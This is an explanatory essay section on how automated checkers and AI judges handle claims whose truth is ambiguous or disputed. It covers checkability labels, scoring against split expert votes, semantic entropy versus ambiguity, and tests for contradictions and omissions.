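### Which claims a model thinks it can check

Before checking anything, an automatic checker has to decide which claims a lookup or a calculation could settle. Even people find this hard. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) had three annotators label 100 sentences from the Israeli parliament. All three identified the same claims in only 65 of them. The researchers say that whether a claim is worth checking is highly subjective. General-purpose GPT models predicted the annotators' labels rather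 poorly, while Hebrew models trained on those labels were much more accurate.

In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested the same ability on conditions in rules. Code can check whether a company keeps its logs for 24 months, but somebody has to judge whether a disclosure is adequate. Rhodes, who works at Confidential Core AI, asked four models to sort 832 conditions into those that code can check and those that need judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99, but much less on conditions from the EU AI Act and American financial rules, with kappas between 0.20 and 0.50.

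The table shows how many conditions two of the models called checkable.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations (231 conditions) | 41 | 145 |
| Rules for an AI agent (73 conditions) | 62 | 48 |

GPT-4o was by far the more cautious of the two on regulations but the less cautious on the agent's rules, so a developer can't solve the problem by picking the cautious model. Requiring all four models to agree helped on regulations, where 97.0% of the conditions they all called checkable were in fact checkable. It helped less on the agent's rules (83%), because the models tended to make the same mistake there. These percentages are uncertain, since a language model also supplied the reference labels for the real rules.

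The models may disagree for good reason, because the conditions are ambiguous, but their responses to rewording are evidence against this. When the conditions were reworded without changing their meaning, Claude Opus changed its label for 33% of borderline conditions and 5% of controls, and GPT-4o for 44% and 7%. A person who was torn might waver too, but whether a condition is checkable shouldn't depend on its phrasing. Rhodes argues against ambiguity partly on the ground that the models' labels were confident instead of hedged, but this isn't evidence because the instructions didn't allow hedging.

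Most of the models were old, although a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later was even more likely to call conditions checkable. The study also didn't test claims in explanations, but its remedy applies to them too. Rhodes has the model write the check and then tests whether it works, rather than relying on the model's claim that a condition is checkable. Someone using an AI verifier on an explanation can likewise ask it which observation or document would settle each claim, and treat its verdict as an opinion if it can't name one.

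### Scoring against a split among experts

When specialists disagree, test designers usually use the majority's answer as the reference label. Suppose ten engineers are asked whether "resonance" is an acceptable word for what happened to the bridge, and six say yes. The label is then "yes", just as it would be if all ten had said yes.

A checker can keep this information by scoring an AI judge against the spread of the experts' answers. The judge gives each answer a probability, and the checker compares these probabilities with the share of experts who chose each answer. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare stated probabilities with exact ones, and a lower value means a closer match.

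| | Experts split 10 to 0 | Experts split 6 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that says 95% yes | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Judge that says 60% yes | 0.51 | 0 |

Both judges match the majority in both columns, but each scores well in only one. This kind of score needs more experts than a majority vote does. If six out of ten engineers say yes, the share among all such engineers could be anywhere from about 30% to 85%.

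A vote also can't show whether the experts disagree or each consider both answers reasonable. The votes in the two panels below have the same result. In panel 2, the eight engineers who accept both answers split evenly when they have to choose.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 6 | 2 |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 8 |
| Vote when each must choose one | 6 to 4 | 6 to 4 |
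| Share who consider "no" reasonable | 40% | 80% |

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that the experts' views can't be recovered from such votes unless the options cover every combination of views. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe", with an instruction to choose it when both answers are reasonable, would meet this condition. The physicians in HealthBench voted only yes or no, so their votes don't show how many of their disagreements were firm.

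If the options can't cover every combination, Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking people to select all the answers they consider reasonable, asking the AI judge the same thing several times, and comparing the results:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}(h_{ik} - j_{ik})^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, $h_{ik}$ is the share of people who consider answer $k$ reasonable for text $i$, and $j_{ik}$ is the share of the judge's attempts that include that answer. If a judge includes "yes" in 90% of its attempts and "no" in 70%, its error is (1.0 − 0.9)² + (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.02 for panel 2 and (0.6 − 0.9)² + (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.18 for panel 1, although the two panels' votes are identical.

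The choice of method can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. When the task was to spot toxic comments, ordinary votes ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second from last. Measured against all the answers that people consider reasonable, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. (The largest such gap is 31% in the final version of the paper, which covers nine models.)

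Part of that result is simulated. The existing data contained only people's votes, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how often someone who voted "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". When the assumed rate was below about 20% to 30%, comparing the judge with the spread of ordinary votes picked judges that were nearly as good. The extra question is therefore worth asking only if experts often see more than one reasonable answer. A checker can find out by asking experts both kinds of question about a small sample of texts, and 100 were enough in the simulations.

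### When a model's answers differ for good reason

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers spread across different meanings. Suppose that a model has to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. It says "Royalists" five times and "Parliamentarians" five times. The entropy is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.5) \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy would also be 0.69 if the model gave June and July equal probability as the month the bridge opened. The same value can therefore occur when the model lacks the answer and when it can give the correct answer for each of the two possible subjects.

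Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, posted in November 2025, separate the two with an equation:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p_k}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p^*_k}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p^*_k \ln \frac{p^*_k}{p_k}}_{\text{ignorance}}$$

$p_k$ is the share of the model's answers with meaning $k$, and $p^*_k$ is the share that ought to have that meaning. If each faction ought to get half the answers and does, the ambiguity is 0.69 and the ignorance is 0. The opening month has one right answer, which the model gives half the time, so the ambiguity is 0 and the ignorance is −ln 0.5, or 0.69.

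If a question has only one right answer, a model whose answers are widely spread (high entropy) can't be giving that answer most of the time, so it doesn't know the answer. Low entropy usually means the model does know, provided that it does well on average. Neither inference holds when several answers may be valid. Tomov and colleagues prove that in this case, no calculation based only on the spread of a model's answers can distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. This is a mathematical result, so it applies to strong and weak models alike.

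To test this on real questions, the researchers estimated $p^*_k$ by counting how often English Wikipedia states each valid answer. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, this gave 35% for heat, 36% for fuel and 29% for oxygen. They then measured how often semantic entropy correctly identified which of two questions a model was more ignorant about, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranges cover six open models.

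| Questions | Score for semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA (one right answer) | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| AmbigQA | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| MAQA (several right answers) | 0.52 to 0.59 |

Entropy may still be useful for catching false answers despite these near-random scores. A model that always says "heat" when asked for one part of the fire triangle is always right, but this measure counts it as ignorant because it never mentions fuel or oxygen. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown an ideal model would name facts as often as Wikipedia does.

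*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) looks at false answers more directly. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one with so little context that the model should ask for clarification. They tested 16 confidence measures on five models. The score in the next table is 0 if discarding the least certain answers works no better than discarding at random, and 1 if it removes the errors first.

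| Questions | Semantic entropy | The model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Several right answers | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| One right answer, mixed with questions that lack context | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The measures were less informative when the subject was ambiguous, but still useful. A smaller test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same decline. When several answers were valid, right answers looked doubtful because they varied. When context was missing, models almost never asked for it. They settled on one reading and often repeated it, which made their answers look too certain. For example, a model that says ten times in a row that the bridge did not resonate may be using the same definition every time.

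Staliūnaitė and colleagues, who cite the findings of Tomov and colleagues, try to repair the measures by estimating ambiguity separately. They train one program to predict errors on clear questions and another to predict errors on ambiguous ones, then combine them:

$$\hat{c} = (1 - \hat{a})\,E_u(x) + \hat{a}\,E_a(x)$$

$x$ stands for the confidence measures, $E_u$ and $E_a$ are the predictors for clear and ambiguous questions, and $\hat{a}$ is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous. The proof by Tomov and colleagues does not apply to this method because the estimate uses labels that mark which training questions are ambiguous. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on the same 0-to-1 scale.

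| | Without the ambiguity estimate | With it |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, six measures combined | 0.555 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, six measures combined | 0.787 | 0.795 |

The improvement is large for semantic entropy alone and small for the six measures together. Even the small gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results. The estimate of ambiguity is also weak. For AmbigQA, it ranks an ambiguous question above a clear one about 70% of the time. In one example, the program put the chance of ambiguity at 0.53 for a question about the number of levels in Pac-Man, which people count in different ways, and at 0.44 for one about the number of lines in a sonnet.

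Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous doesn't seem to be a good substitute. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues report in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* that earlier attempts did about as well as guessing. If a question is ambiguous, it is better to clarify it before anyone checks the answer. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite clear medical questions in the vague way that patients often write, such as leaving out their other conditions when asking whether they can take ibuprofen. Four open models answered the vague versions less accurately. A system that detected vague questions from the model's internal state and asked for the missing details raised accuracy by 9.48% on average. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes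 a method meant to identify which words in a question cause the uncertainty. These methods don't help if the evidence conflicts or nobody knows the answer.

### What a checker can still test

An explanation of a disputed subject can be written so that most of it is testable. Here is one for the bridge:

The bridge's deck began to twist in a steady wind, and the twisting drew energy from the air until the deck broke. Billah and Scanlan argued that this was fundamentally different from forced resonance. But if "resonance" means any motion that builds up at a natural frequency, the bridge did resonate. Specialists still disagree about what started the twisting.

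The second sentence attributes a view to two people, so a checker can test the attribution by reading their article, without deciding whether the view is right. Attributions to groups take more work to check. A claim about what "most engineers think" needs support from a survey or several independent reviews, and one engineer's article isn't enough.

The third sentence is conditional, so it is true if the bridge's motion meets the stated definition. People who dislike the definition can still agree that the motion meets it. Many disputed claims become testable when the writer states the assumption they depend on. But the definition has to be one that people use, because a writer who can define words freely can make almost any claim true.

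A checker can also look for contradictions. If the text later said that the bridge never resonated, without changing the definition, it would be wrong whichever side is right about the word. Splitting a text into claims can hide this kind of error. Lewis and colleagues tested VISTA on 500 conversations, half of which contained a contradiction. In one, a speaker said that their brother lived out of town, and later that their brother lived in the city. Taken separately, the two claims could be about two brothers. GPT-5 found 15.2% of the contradictions when it was given each claim and the earlier ones, and 86.4% when it was also given the full conversation. Asking GPT-5 to judge the conversation directly worked about as well, so giving a strong model the whole text and asking whether it contains a contradiction may be enough.

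A checker can test for omissions by listing the main positions before reading the explanation. The text above says that specialists disagree about how the twisting started but names none of their accounts. It scores zero out of three against a list containing the slipped cable band, internal resonance and the slack cables discussed earlier. The list should come from specialists' reviews and reflect how much support each position has. Otherwise a text could score well by giving a fringe theory as much space as the leading one.

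The first sentence, that the twisting drew energy from the air, is unqualified, and the last covers the dispute. Both are appropriate, because the disagreement is about how the twisting began. A checker can test whether a text separates the settled points from the disputed ones by showing it to readers who don't know the subject and asking them which points specialists agree on. Readers of the original bridge explanation would probably say that specialists agree on all of it.

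### When "ambiguous" is an excuse

People can excuse a wrong answer by calling the question ambiguous, and a scoring rule can build in the same excuse. In one of the yes-or-no question sets that Staliūnaitė and colleagues used, both "yes" and "no" count as correct for contested questions, so all five models scored 100% on those regardless of what they knew. On the clear questions, they scored between 17% and 56%. The published scores imply that only 18 of the 100 test questions were clear, so a model that got 3 of those 18 right still scored 85% overall.

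There are several ways to find out whether the excuse is fair:

1. **Fix the readings in advance.** The checker writes down the reasonable readings before seeing the explanation, then judges it under each one. The original bridge explanation fails under both senses of "resonance", because its claim about the vortex frequency is false either way.
2. **Look for informed people on the other side.** If nobody defends the answer after seeing the evidence, it is an error. In the review of fact-checking labels by Seo and colleagues, calling every disputed case ambiguous would have hidden 117 plain mistakes.
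3. **Reword the question.** If a model's answer changes when the meaning hasn't, as in Rhodes's experiment, the model is probably part of the problem.
4. **Mix in settled questions.** A model that always says "experts disagree" will be right about every real dispute. Suppose that it says so for 45 of 50 disputed questions and 40 of 50 settled ones. Its statement that experts disagree is then only slightly more likely when they do (90%) than when they don't (80%), so a reader should give it almost no weight.
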